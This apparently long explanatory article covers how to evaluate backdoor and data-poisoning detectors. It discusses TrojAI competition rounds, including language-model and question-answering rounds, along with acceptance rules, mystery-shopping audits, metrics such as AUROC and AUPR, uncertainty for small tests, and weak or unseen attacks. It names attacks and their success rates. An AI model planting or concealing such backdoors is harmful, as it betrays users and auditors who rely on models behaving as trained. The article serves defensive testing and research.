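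The programme responded by publishing fewer training models. A team with 1,000 labelled examples can train a classifier to recognise whatever distinguishes clean from backdoored models in that round, but a team with a dozen needs a method that already works and only has to be adjusted. Reese and colleagues add that having few examples is closer to practice, since someone who inspects a downloaded model rarely has a thousand similar ones with known labels. In some later rounds, the programme released only one clean and one backdoored model. The numbers did not fall steadily, and a network-traffic round in March 2024 had 384 training models. Most teams adapted their methods to having few or even no backdoored examples.

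### Which models get into the test

Some training runs produce inaccurate models or backdoors that don't work, so evaluators set minimum standards that a model must meet to enter the test. In TrojAI's question-answering round of August 2023, a backdoored model needed an F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 of how well its answers match the correct ones) above 0.75 on clean questions. It also needed a score above 0.75 on triggered questions, where the attacker's answer counted as correct.

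The models left over from the rounds outnumber the ones used. Reese and colleagues count 28,235 leftover models, including 15,464 from the March 2021 sentiment round. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), the public record for this collection, some models were left out because they were spare, and others because they fell short on accuracy or attack success rate. The total is therefore not a count of failed attacks. NIST warns that the models may be poorly trained and advises users to check the information supplied with each one.

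A minimum attack success rate limits the test to strong backdoors, as did the 80% rule that Yang and colleagues applied to poisoned datasets. But an attacker who can try the trigger many times may be content with a weak backdoor. TrojAI ran a study of whether weak backdoors are harder to detect, but a test that excludes them cannot answer that question.

Requiring a minimum accuracy can introduce a subtler bias. If a trigger makes training less stable, most models with that trigger may fall below the minimum. The few that pass are those in which the backdoor interfered least with normal learning, so they may not be typical. Applying the rule only to the backdoored group is worse, because the clean group then contains poor models and the backdoored group does not.

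In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a pool of 288 object detectors, which are models that find and label the objects in a picture. They used two datasets and two architectures. For each of the four combinations, they kept 18 clean models and 18 backdoored models for each of three attacks, giving 72 clean and 216 backdoored models in total. The attacks made the trigger cause wrong labels, missing objects or imaginary objects across the whole scene.

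Wang and colleagues judged the attacks by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model finds and labels objects. A backdoored model had to score above 0.6 on clean pictures and below 0.05 on triggered ones, so the trigger had to ruin the model's output almost completely. They discarded attacks that did less damage.

Wang and colleagues' detector, DistScan, counts how often a model predicts each class on clean pictures, before the model removes duplicate and weak predictions. It compares these frequencies with those in the training data, on the theory that backdoor training distorts the model's predictions. On average, it classified 97% of the models correctly. An attack strong enough to wreck every triggered scene presumably distorts the frequencies more than a mild one, so the acceptance rule may have made the task easier for DistScan. The choice of threshold also helped,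 because Wang and colleagues gave each method, including the rivals, the threshold that produced its highest accuracy on the test models. They also tried setting the threshold from clean models only.

The choice of attacks affected the comparison at least as much. A rival method, ODSCAN, flagged none of the models and so scored exactly 50% in every setting. It searches for a local trigger that turns one class of object into another, but the pool contained only attacks that affect the whole scene. Wang and colleagues then trained another 360 models with other attacks and architectures. On these, DistScan's average AUROC (the area under the curve of true against false positive rate, where 0.5 is chance) was 0.87, compared with about 0.97 in the original pool. ODSCAN scored 0.58, slightly better than chance.

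Each result also uses only 36 models from the pool, 18 backdoored and 18 clean, so one misclassified model changes the accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. All three attacks on a given dataset and architecture share the same 18 clean models, so one unusual clean model can affect three results.

### Mystery shopping

TrojAI's detectors had to classify models that others had trained, without information about how they were trained. The task is easier for an inspector who can order a model to specification. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical consumer-protection authority that poses as an ordinary customer of a company that trains models for others. The authority supplies the data and knows the full training recipe, so its only uncertainty is whether the company has added something.

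The backdoors in question are semantic, which means that the trigger is a whole category of natural images unrelated to the task. For example, the company might add pictures of flowers to the training set of a classifier for animals and vehicles, all labelled as trucks. There is no patch or pattern to search for. The authority's procedure has four steps:

1. Order a model from the company, with fixed data, architecture and training settings.
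2. On trusted machines, train 14 clean models by the same recipe, changing only the random seeds that set the starting weights and the order of the data. Train 14 more with semantic backdoors.
3. Run a fixed set of images through all the models, measure how differently each pair responds, and give each model a score, the median distance from the clean models.
4. Choose the threshold that best separates the authority's own clean and backdoored models, and apply it to the company's model.

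To test this, Berta and colleagues treated each of the 28 models in turn as the suspect and set the threshold using the other 27. They report Youden's J, which is the share of backdoored models caught plus the share of clean models correctly passed, minus 1. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0. On CIFAR-10, with ordinary test images as the fixed set, the method scored 0.86, or two mistakes in 28. On models trained to resist adversarial examples, it scored 1.00. K-Arm, a trigger-inversion method, scored 0.36 on the ordinary models and about zero on the resistant ones, probably because it looks for small triggers and there were none.

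These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Berta and colleagues tried 100 combinations of image set, distance measure and averaging rule, and chose their standard settings after seeing the results on the same models. In a fairer test, they kept the distance measure and averaging rule but used three other architectures. With the ordinary test images, J was 1.00 for two of them and 0.86 for the third.

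When choosing the outside category for a backdoor, they also excluded the one that clean models already tended to place in the target class. This exclusion resembles an acceptance rule and is reasonable, since poisoning with that category would add little, but it removes the cases in which a clean and a backdoored model are most alike.

A pool of 28 models can be enough here because the clean ones differ only in their random seed. Berta and colleagues note that two earlier methods, which train a classifier to recognise backdoored models in general, needed more than 1,000 models each. However, the threshold is valid only for one training recipe, so another task needs another 28 models. Varying the seed may also fail to cover every harmless difference between models. If the company's hardware or software affected training in a way that the authority's did not, a clean model could look suspicious.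 A clean result also applies only to the model that the authority bought, because the company may supply other customers with a different one.

Mystery-shopping results and TrojAI results therefore can't go in the same ranking. Berta and colleagues say their method does not fit TrojAI's leaderboard because it needs the complete clean dataset and several clean models.

### A checklist for matching the two groups

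An evaluator can work through these points before running any detector:

- Use every architecture in both groups, in the same proportions. If all the large networks are backdoored, size alone gives the answer.
- Draw the clean training data from the same source for both groups, with the same number of classes and the same image processing. Give some clean models the trigger on correctly labelled examples.
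- Train both groups for similar numbers of epochs, with the same ranges of learning rate, batch size and resistance training. If a backdoored model needs extra epochs for the backdoor to take hold, give a clean one the same number.
- Start both groups from the same source models, or start all of them from fresh random weights.
- Compare clean accuracy across the groups, including the spread as well as the average, and apply any minimum to both.
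- Run every trigger on the clean models, and record the attack success rate of each backdoored one.
- Publish how many models the acceptance rules removed from each group and why, and keep the weak backdoors for a separate test.
- Try to separate the groups with a simple classifier that sees only the architecture, accuracy, number of epochs and file size. If it does clearly better than chance on models it hasn't seen, rebuild the collection.

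## Choosing metrics and judging their uncertainty

With an answer key, an evaluator can sort every verdict into one of four groups. A bad item (a poisoned image, a triggered input or a backdoored model) is a true positive (TP) if the detector flags it and a false negative (FN) if it doesn't. A good item is a false positive (FP) if the detector flags it and a true negative (TN) if it doesn't. The usual metrics combine these counts, either at one threshold or across all thresholds.

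| Metric | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | False alarms: a detector that flags everything scores 100% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Missed items: a detector that flags nothing scores 0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Missed items, and the effect of how common bad items are |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Good items correctly passed, and which kind of error is the problem |
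| AUROC | Area under the curve of true against false positive rate | Where in the ranking the errors fall, and which threshold to use |
| AUPR | Area under the curve of precision against recall | Its own chance level, and which threshold to use |
| True positive rate at, say, a 1% false positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) at the threshold where FP / (FP + TN) = 0.01 | Everything at other thresholds |

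F1 is the most common F-measure. The general form is (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall), and a β above 1 gives recall more weight.

Papers don't always count true positives in the same way. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* compares its detector, HTell, with an earlier one, BARBIE. HTell feeds random noise into a model's final classification layer and checks whether one class gets an unusual share of the predictions. To score a true positive, HTell has to flag the model and name the attacker's target class, while BARBIE only has to flag the model. A high true positive rate is therefore easier to achieve with BARBIE, as the paper notes under its results.

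### The base rate

Suppose a detector catches 90% of the poisoned images in the running example and has a false positive rate of 5%. At a poisoning rate of 1%, there are 600 poisoned and 59,400 clean images. The detector flags 540 poisoned images and 2,970 clean ones, so its precision is 540 / 3,510, or about 15%. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the same detector has a precision of about 49%.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images caught | Clean images flagged | Precision | F1 |
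|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 270 of 300 | 2,985 of 59,700 | 8% | 0.15 |
| 1% | 540 of 600 | 2,970 of 59,400 | 15% | 0.26 |
| 5% | 2,700 of 3,000 | 2,850 of 57,000 | 49% | 0.63 |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. If π is the share of bad items, precision equals π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR), so it rises with π even when the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) stay the same. F1 rises with it. Readers therefore can't directly compare F1 scores from papers that use different poisoning rates, and need to compare TPR and FPR instead.

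Plain accuracy is an even worse metric. The detector in the 1% row classifies 95% of the images correctly, but a program that never flags anything classifies 99% correctly.

Whether a precision of 15% is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged items. A company that discards them loses 5% of its clean digits, which may do little harm. If staff have to review every flagged image, they review 6.5 for each poisoned one they find. The detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.9% to reach 50% precision at the same recall.

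### Measuring the whole ranking

AUROC and AUPR don't require a threshold because they use only how the detector ranks the items. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counted as half. Cho, Matthews and Harel (2018), in *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, estimate it by comparing every bad item with every good one, awarding 1 when the bad item scores higher and ½ for a tie, and dividing the total by the number of pairs. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of bad items, so guessing gives 0.5 at any poisoning rate.

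*Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020) gives the chance level for AUPR as the number of bad items divided by the number of all items. If the ranking is random, the flagged items contain the same share of poison as the whole dataset at any threshold. The chance level is therefore 0.005, 0.01 and 0.05 at the three poisoning rates that Du and colleagues used. An AUPR of 0.30 is 30 times the chance level at a poisoning rate of 1% and six times at 5%. AUPR should rise between those rates even if the detector has not improved.

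AUROC can conceal large differences between detectors. Consider two invented ones, run on the digits at a poisoning rate of 1%:

- Detector A ranks half of the poisoned images above every clean image and scatters the other half at random.
- Detector B ranks all the poisoned images together, above 75% of the clean images and below the remaining 25%.

Detectors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.75. With A, a user can remove 300 poisoned images without a false alarm, but with B, the user gets 14,850 false alarms before reaching the first poisoned image. AUPR does distinguish the two detectors, at about 0.52 for A and 0.02 for B.

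Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that a curve of true positive rate against false positive rate can look reassuring when good items far outnumber bad ones, because readers misjudge how many false alarms a small false positive rate produces.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common conclusion that AUPR is the better metric whenever bad items are rare. They prove two identities, in which the average runs over thresholds set at the scores of the bad items:

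- AUROC = 1 − average of FPR
- AUPR = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / share of all items above the threshold)

The important difference is the division in the second line. Near the top of the ranking, few items lie above the threshold, so a false alarm there lowers AUPR a lot. Suppose the highest-ranked image is clean and the second is poisoned. Swapping them raises the precision at the first poisoned image from 50% to 100%. The same swap at ranks 10,000 and 10,001 barely changes precision. Either swap raises AUROC by the same tiny amount.

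On this view, the choice of metric depends on which mistakes matter, not only on how rare poisoned images are. AUPR suits a company whose staff can only inspect the few hundred most suspicious images. It suits automatic removal less well, because poisoned images with low scores stay in the training set, and a few hundred of them may be enough to keep the backdoor working. I wouldn't treat either metric as a default, and a test can easily report both.

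Pooling several datasets into one AUPR causes a related problem. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups of items, one with 5% positives and one with 1%, and repeatedly adjusted the scores to improve either AUROC or AUPR for the pool. Optimising AUROC improved both groups together, while optimising AUPR improved the 5% group most and, in one version of the experiment, worsened the ranking within the 1% group. They were studying fairness between groups of people, and their results on real data were mixed where the two groups had similar rates of positives. But 1% and 5% are also the most common poisoning rates in backdoor papers, so it's safer to calculate AUPR separately for each rate than to choose a detector by its pooled score.

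The two metrics agree on which detector is better when one detector's curve lies above the other's everywhere. *Resolving power* (2023) explains that they can disagree when the curves cross, and that AUPR then favours the detector with better results at low false positive rates. It also warns that a precision-recall curve drawn from a small, unbalanced sample estimates the true curve imprecisely.

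The true positive rate at a fixed low false positive rate is often easier to interpret than either area. At a false positive rate of 1%, detector A catches about 50% of the poison and detector B catches none. The evaluator has to choose the false positive rate in advance and have enough clean items to measure it. The digits include 59,400 clean items, which is enough to measure a rate of 1%, but in a collection with 20 clean models, a single false alarm gives a rate of 5%.

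### When most of the test items are bad

Model collections can have the opposite imbalance. HTell's main benchmark has 4,850 backdoored models and 426 clean ones. A detector that guessed at random would score about 92% on average precision, a common way of calculating AUPR, because that is the share of models that are backdoored.

The HTell paper reports a true positive rate of 99.03% and a false positive rate of 2.11% there, rather than average precision. These rates, which don't depend on the proportion of backdoored models in the test set, correspond to 47 missed backdoored models and 9 clean models wrongly flagged.

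Average precision appears only in a separate experiment on "poisoned model zoos", collections in which an auditor has no trusted models for setting a threshold. The paper gives no formula for it and doesn't report chance levels, but chance is roughly the share of backdoored models in the collection. For ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, HTell scored 91.45% with 10 backdoored and 100 clean models, where chance is 9.1%, and 95.29% with 100 of each, where chance is 50%. Rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect ranking is 1, both scores are about 0.91. This correction is rough, but it suggests that the apparent improvement came from the larger share of backdoored models.

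Two rows of the same table, one for each dataset, list 70 backdoored and 10 clean models. Every other row lists 100 clean models, so the 10 may be a misprint. The chance level is 87.5% if 10 is correct and 41% if it should be 100.

Precision and F1 are just as misleading on such a mix. In the paper's test on a smaller set of 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models, BARBIE flagged 87.85% of the backdoored models and 59.05% of the clean ones. A detector that flags more than half of all clean models is of little use, yet those rates give a precision of 90% and an F1 of 0.89. Flagging every model would give a higher F1 of 0.92.

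The mix of clean and backdoored models also matters when applying HTell's own result. In a repository of 10,000 models, 100 of them backdoored, HTell would flag 99 of the backdoored models and about 209 clean ones at its published rates, so its precision would be 32%.

### Why TrojAI changed its metric

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector assigns probability p to a model having a backdoor, the penalty is −ln p when the model is backdoored and −ln(1 − p) when it is clean. The detector's score is its average penalty. For a clean model, the penalty is 2.3 at p = 0.9, 6.9 at p = 0.999 and infinite at p = 1.

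Reese and colleagues found that the early detectors were often right with a threshold of 0.5, but their probabilities were badly calibrated. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the models it gives a probability of 0.8 have a backdoor. Teams spent a lot of time on calibration and learned to clip their probabilities, keeping them away from 0 and 1.

Clipping probabilities can greatly improve a detector's cross-entropy. Suppose that a detector judges 100 models, always with a probability of 0.001 or 0.999, and gets five of them wrong. Its cross-entropy is about 0.35, roughly the programme's target, which *TOP* (2021) gives as half of ln 2. If the team clips the probabilities to 0.05 and 0.95, the score improves to 0.20, although the detector makes the same five mistakes. Clipping is reasonable here, since a detector that is right 95% of the time shouldn't assign probabilities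 of 99.9%, but the better score doesn't show that the detector has become better at finding backdoors.

*TOP* and *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* both describe cross-entropy as the stricter metric, because it measures calibration as well as separation. However, a better cross-entropy does not always come with a better AUROC. *Cassandra* (2020) reproduces a TrojAI leaderboard from June 2020 on which one team, UCF-XR, had two entries. The entry with the higher AUROC (0.9575 against 0.9563) had the worse cross-entropy (0.3149 against 0.2882). Another team, IceTorch, had a better cross-entropy than that entry, at 0.2891, but an AUROC of only 0.9320.

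The programme eventually made AUROC its main metric. Since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, clipping and recalibration no longer helped, and teams could concentrate on separating the two groups.

AUROC does not measure whether a detector's threshold is well chosen. Even if a detector ranks a whole test set perfectly, a user with only one downloaded model may have no way to tell whether its score is high. For example, HTell averages the probability that a model gives each class over many random inputs, and flags the model if the highest average exceeds a threshold. In one experiment, that threshold was 0.179 for classifiers of house numbers and 0.081 for classifiers of traffic signs. The house-number classifiers have ten classes whose averages add up to 1, so the highest is always at least 0.1. HTell would therefore flag all of them, clean or not, if it used the traffic-sign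 threshold. An AUROC calculated separately for each task would not reveal this problem.

### Setting a threshold without the test labels

The simplest way to set a threshold without knowing which test items are backdoored is to use the highest score among some trusted clean items. If there are n such items, a new clean item from the same source has a 1 / (n + 1) chance of scoring higher. The expected false positive rate is therefore about 0.3% with 300 clean images and 9% with 10 clean models. An evaluator who wants a rate of 1% needs at least 99 clean items.

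The second method also uses backdoored examples. *TOP* turns its detection score into a probability with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores of a few labelled models. Over 500 random draws, it reached a cross-entropy of 0.5 with 4 to 32 labelled models, depending on the round, which is better than guessing but short of the programme's target.

HTell's settings came from 85 clean and 485 backdoored models outside the main test set. The threshold for each architecture was the one that caught the most backdoored models while keeping the false positive rate below 5%. The main benchmark has 12 architectures, so there were about seven clean models for each if they were spread evenly. With seven models, a rate below 5% means no false alarms. A variant aimed at clean-label attacks was tuned on 10 clean and 24 backdoored models, and it then flagged 3 of 30 clean test models.

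A third option is to flag a fixed share of the items, such as the top 2%. This needs no trusted data, but it requires a guess at the poisoning rate.

The trusted items used for calibration may not be clean. Suppose 10 of 1,000 calibration images are poisoned and get the highest scores. If an evaluator sets the threshold to flag 1% of the calibration set, those ten are the only images flagged. The threshold then falls among the scores of poisoned images, and the detector misses any poisoned image that scores below it. A test can include this case by deliberately contaminating the calibration set.

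Whichever method the evaluator uses, the report should give both the threshold's intended and actual false positive rates. A large gap between them suggests that the calibration items don't resemble the test items.

### After removing the flagged data

The practical value of sample-level detection depends on what happens when someone removes the flagged images and retrains the model, which detection rates don't measure. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the detector in the base-rate example leaves 60 poisoned images among 56,490, or 0.1%. At 5%, it leaves 300 among 54,450, or 0.55%. Du and colleagues' backdoor worked on 47.85% of triggered digits at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, so in the 5% case, catching 90% of the poisoned images could still leave a backdoor that works about half the time.

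An evaluator should therefore retrain the model and report three things:

- The attack success rate of the retrained model.
- Its clean accuracy.
- The number of clean examples lost, in total and for each class. A loss of 5% overall may include most of a rare class.

It also helps to train a comparison model on the same data with exactly the poisoned images removed. The difference in clean accuracy between the two models then shows how much accuracy is lost to false alarms.

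A low attack success rate means little unless clean accuracy is also reported, because a model too damaged to classify clean inputs will also rarely give the attacker's answer. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of the defence papers at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported the attack success rate, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy. In their own CIFAR-100 experiments, two defences, AIBD and Metasift, suppressed the clean-label attack Narcissus only by cutting clean accuracy below 10%. A third, Trap and Replace, left an attack success rate of about 22% and clean accuracy of about 53%.

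They also ask authors to report running time, measured on the same hardware with and without the defence. HTell took an average of 12.69 milliseconds per model, while Neural Cleanse took more than 24 hours for a model trained on Tiny ImageNet.

### How much a small test can show

Tests of model-level detectors often use few clean models, so a perfect score is weak evidence of a low false positive rate. Several tables in the HTell paper list false positive rates of 0/10. A detector with a true rate of 26% would still raise no false alarms on ten clean models about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), so 26% is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate. For n clean models and no false alarms, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

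| Clean models, none flagged | Upper bound on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

When a test produces some false alarms, an ordinary confidence interval for a proportion gives the uncertainty in the false alarm rate. HTell's 9 false alarms on 426 clean models give a 95% interval of roughly 1.1% to 4.0%. In the imaginary repository of 10,000 models, that rate would produce about 110 to 390 false alarms.

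AUROC needs a different calculation, because each model takes part in many pairs. The usual approximation, by Hanley and McNeil, uses the AUROC itself (A), the number of backdoored models (m) and the number of clean ones (n):

Variance = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn), where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

TrojAI's language-model round of April 2024 had only 12 test models. If six were backdoored and six clean, and a detector had an AUROC of 0.9, the formula would give a variance of 0.0096 and a standard error of 0.098. Cho and colleagues divide by (m − 1)(n − 1) instead of mn, because the original version tends to underestimate the variance, and this raises the standard error to 0.117. Such a test has only 36 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, so reversing the order of one pair changes the AUROC by 0.028.

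Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 0.71 to 1.09, but an AUROC cannot exceed 1. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* addresses the same problem, for an AUROC of 0.9 with ten positives, by calculating the interval on the scale of ln(A / (1 − A)) and converting back. For the 12 models, this gives 0.52 to 0.99, or 0.41 to 0.99 with the larger standard error. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 in this test might therefore be nearly perfect or no better than chance. With 100 models in each group, the standard error falls to 0.023. All these formulas are approximations for large samples, so the figures for 12 models are rough.

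Two detectors tested on the same models need a paired comparison. Some models are hard for both, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and intervals computed separately for each detector can overlap even when one is reliably better. Cho and colleagues point to DeLong's method, which accounts for this correlation when comparing AUROCs. For yes-or-no verdicts, the evaluator can count how often each detector is right on the models where they disagree.

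Running a detector again on the same models doesn't make the sample larger. Ten runs on 12 models produce 120 verdicts, and entering these into the Hanley–McNeil formula as 60 backdoored and 60 clean models would give a standard error of 0.029 instead of 0.098. The repeats are useful for measuring how much the detector's own randomness affects its verdicts, and the 500 draws in *TOP* show how much the choice of calibration models matters. Neither provides evidence about models the detector has not seen. Medical researchers face the same problem when one patient has several tumours, and *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, a meta-analysis, warns that the formula may then understate the uncertainty.

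Different models can also be less independent than they seem. Reese and colleagues note that models fine-tuned from one source are likely to end up with similar weights, so 50 of them may provide less information than 50 trained from scratch. If a collection comes from several sources, the evaluator can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole families of models instead of individual models. The 600 poisoned digits in one training set are also less independent than they seem, because they share a trigger and a trained model. If the evaluator treats them as independent, a recall of 90% has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, but recall could easily change by more than that if the model were retrained with another random seed.

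## Testing on weak, unseen and adaptive attacks

A detector's score applies only to the attack, attack strength and kind of model used in the test. Du and colleagues tested on the digits with one trigger, one label mapping and three poisoning rates, so their results don't show how well the method would work with a different trigger, a larger network or an attacker who has read their paper. An evaluator can find out by changing one of these conditions at a time while keeping the detector's settings fixed.

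### What published tests cover

Most papers test only a few conditions. Abad and colleagues reviewed how 183 defence papers ran their tests. Over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% used ImageNet-1K. (The review's conclusion says that 73% used only the two small datasets, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that most papers use three datasets.) About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and designs the attack around it. The share was about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences.

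Only nine papers measured stealthiness, or how well an attack hides. An attack may be hard to see in the images but obvious in the model's activations, or the reverse. For example, WaNet's warped images look normal, but the attack is detectable in the network's internal features. Abad and colleagues therefore recommend choosing attacks that hide in different places rather than adding more of the same kind.

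The attacks in common use are also old. The five most popular all date from 2021 or earlier, as do the five defences that authors most often compare their own with. Some papers compare their defence with no others, and Abad and colleagues list Du, Jia and Song's paper among these.

### The 3,000 experiments

Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, using MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, five attacks and four architectures. One architecture was a vision transformer, a newer design that few defence papers test. They kept each defence at its default settings because a defender facing an unknown attack has no clear way to choose better ones. They acknowledge that this probably understates what some methods can do. The paper gives the number of defences as 16 in some places and 15 in others, perhaps because its table of methods lists 16 names in 15 rows.

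Most of these experiments measure backdoor removal, not detection, but they show how badly results can transfer between datasets. A defence called PDB did very well on MNIST, with clean accuracy of about 99% and attack success below 10%, but it never finished on ImageNet-1K. Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean part of the training data, was the only method that worked on ImageNet-1K, keeping clean accuracy at about 71% and attack success below 2%. But on CIFAR-100, a much smaller and easier dataset, it cut clean accuracy to around 12%.

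Abad and colleagues summarise this variation in one number. For each experiment, they average a defence's attack success rate over the datasets and then take the mean distance of the individual rates from that average. Rates of 10%, 20% and 60% have an average of 30% and a mean distance of 20 points. Three defences scored close to zero, meaning their rates barely varied between datasets. Two of them, Trap and Replace and I-BAU, had cut clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K to below 15%, and the third, PDB, had no ImageNet-1K results. Papers that report a consistency score should therefore also report clean accuracy and the number of failed runs.

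Some of the attacks were weak even without a defence. The clean-label attack Narcissus succeeded on less than 0.2% of triggered MNIST images and less than 2% of triggered ImageNet-1K images. WaNet succeeded on 34% to 48% of triggered CIFAR-100 images, depending on the architecture, so a defence that leaves it with a 30% success rate there has achieved very little.

In one small study of detection, Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models and checked whether Neural Cleanse and two later methods, UNICORN and BAN, identified them. The detectors caught successful BadNets backdoors on several architectures but missed successful Narcissus ones. They did slightly better on ResNet-18, which is from the family of networks that defence papers use most. The description mentions no clean models, so the results don't show how often the detectors raise false alarms.

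### Lower poisoning rates

With less poison in the training data, the target class may stand out less from the others because the trigger affects it less. Some clean classes also have unusually high values because they are easy to recognise, and these classes can hide the target.

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, tested detectors under these conditions. For each attack, they looked for the lowest poisoning rate that still gave a success rate of about 90%. For BadNets on CIFAR-10 they used 0.1%, or 50 of the 50,000 images, and the trigger still worked 99.9% of the time. A low poisoning rate therefore doesn't always mean a weak backdoor, although it did in the digit example.

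They trained ten backdoored models for each attack and ten clean ones, and ran each detector five times on every model. A detection counted only if the method also identified the right target class. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, UNICORN detected 54% of the BadNets backdoors and BTI-DBF, another trigger-inversion method, detected 72%. The paper compares these figures with 95% and 100% at a poisoning rate of 5%.

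Only the lower figures are the paper's own measurements. The higher ones come from the papers that introduced the two detectors, so the gap may also reflect differences in models, training and scoring. Both detectors also raised many false alarms. BTI-DBF originally named a target class for every model, clean or backdoored. Yang, Miller and Kesidis added a threshold, but the version that scored 72% still flagged every clean model, so its score mostly measures how often it picked the right class. With a stricter threshold, it flagged 60% of the clean models and detected only 12% of the backdoors. UNICORN flagged 48% of the clean models.

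The paper contains a better comparison for a different detector, MMBD. MMBD searches for an input that gives one class the largest possible lead over the others, and treats an unusually large lead as a sign of a backdoor. The paper's improved version, MMBD-CSO, uses ten clean images per class to suppress that class's ordinary features during the search. The table shows the share of backdoors each version detected on CIFAR-10. The same team tested both poisoning rates.

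| Attack | Lower rate | MMBD | MMBD-CSO | MMBD at 10% | MMBD-CSO at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 5% | 90% | 88% | 98% | 96% |
| Input-aware | 5% | 76% | 84% | 88% | 96% |
| Label-consistent | 5% | 30% | 76% | 78% | 100% |
| Bpp | 1% | 0% | 36% | 66% | 88% |

MMBD flagged 14% of the clean models and MMBD-CSO flagged 4%. Detection improved as the poisoning rate rose in every row, but by very different amounts. The label-consistent attack is clean-label, so at the 10% rate the attacker must have altered every training image in the target class, which few real attackers could do.

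An attack's difficulty depends on which source classes its trigger works on as well as on its poisoning rate, so a test that varies only the rate can miss a detector's weaknesses. The WaNet row is for an all-to-one attack. When Yang, Miller and Kesidis kept the rate at 5% but made the trigger work on a single source class, MMBD's detection rate fell from 90% to zero and MMBD-CSO's fell from 88% to 20%.

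Wu and colleagues found that filtering methods do worse at high poisoning rates, and the CIFAR-100 experiments by Abad and colleagues include an example. Spectral Signatures, which discards outlying examples, left an average attack success rate of 41% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 95% at 20%. With Trap and Replace, the average fell from 27% to 18%. These averages cover several attacks and architectures, and the attacks may have been weaker at 0.5% even without a defence. A sweep of poisoning rates should therefore report the attack success rate without any defence at each rate. It should also repeat each test, because in ten trials of BadNets at 0.5%, the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences, while clean accuracy was stable for most.

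### Backdoors that only work sometimes

A trigger that works on 30% of inputs has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Such a backdoor may also leave less evidence in the model, but most test collections have inclusion criteria that exclude it.

Reese and colleagues tested this with models whose backdoors had been too weak for two TrojAI rounds. The question-answering round of August 2023 required an F1 score above 0.75 on triggered questions. The weak models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6, though they answered clean questions about as well as the official backdoored models. The test team measured how well every detector submitted up to March 2024 separated the weak models from the round's original clean ones.

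The detectors did almost as well as before. The median fall in AUROC was less than 0.05, and the detectors that had done best on strong backdoors did not lose noticeably more than the others. This is fairly good evidence that the detectors in this round were not relying on the attack being unusually strong.

The result was different in the language-model round of April 2024, where official backdoors had to work more than 95% of the time. The study also tested detectors on 12 weak models, in which every trigger fell below that level. The four best detectors had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on the official test set, but their results on the weak models varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. With only 12 weak models, the size of the drop is very uncertain. The label "weak" is also broad, since a trigger that works 94% of the time would qualify.

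In another TrojAI experiment, an evaluator could easily have credited attack strength with differences in detection that came mostly from how the team built the poisoned training examples. The team trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to recognise inputs that set off a backdoor. They used 40 language models, including some that had missed the round's entry standards. Across all the backdoors, the probes' AUROC rose with the attack success rate, with a correlation of about 0.8. But the team had built the poisoned examples in two different ways, and the average AUROC was 0.998 for one and 0.865 for the other. The correlation between AUROC and attack success was 0.48 within the first group and −0.20 within the second.

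To isolate how a backdoor's strength affects detection, an evaluator can build several versions of the backdoor that differ as little as possible except in success rate. It then makes sense to report detection results separately for, say, success rates of 10–40%, 40–70% and above 70%, using the same clean models throughout.

### Attacks and architectures missing from the tuning data

A detector that learns its settings from labelled backdoored models may only recognise attacks like those in its tuning data. The direct test is to leave some attacks out of that data and check whether the detector still catches them. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* with their detector, DFBScanner, which uses only the weights and biases of a model's final layer. It calculates up to 62 measurements for each class and flags the model if the overall pattern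 differs too much from that of known clean models.

In its main benchmark, DFBScanner caught 97.2% of 4,320 backdoored models and flagged 4.2% of 382 clean ones. Yu and colleagues chose DFBScanner's settings using a separate set of models, but those contained the same attacks as the benchmark. They also trained the benchmark models with a poisoning rate of 10%, 100 times the BadNets rate that Yang, Miller and Kesidis used on CIFAR-10.

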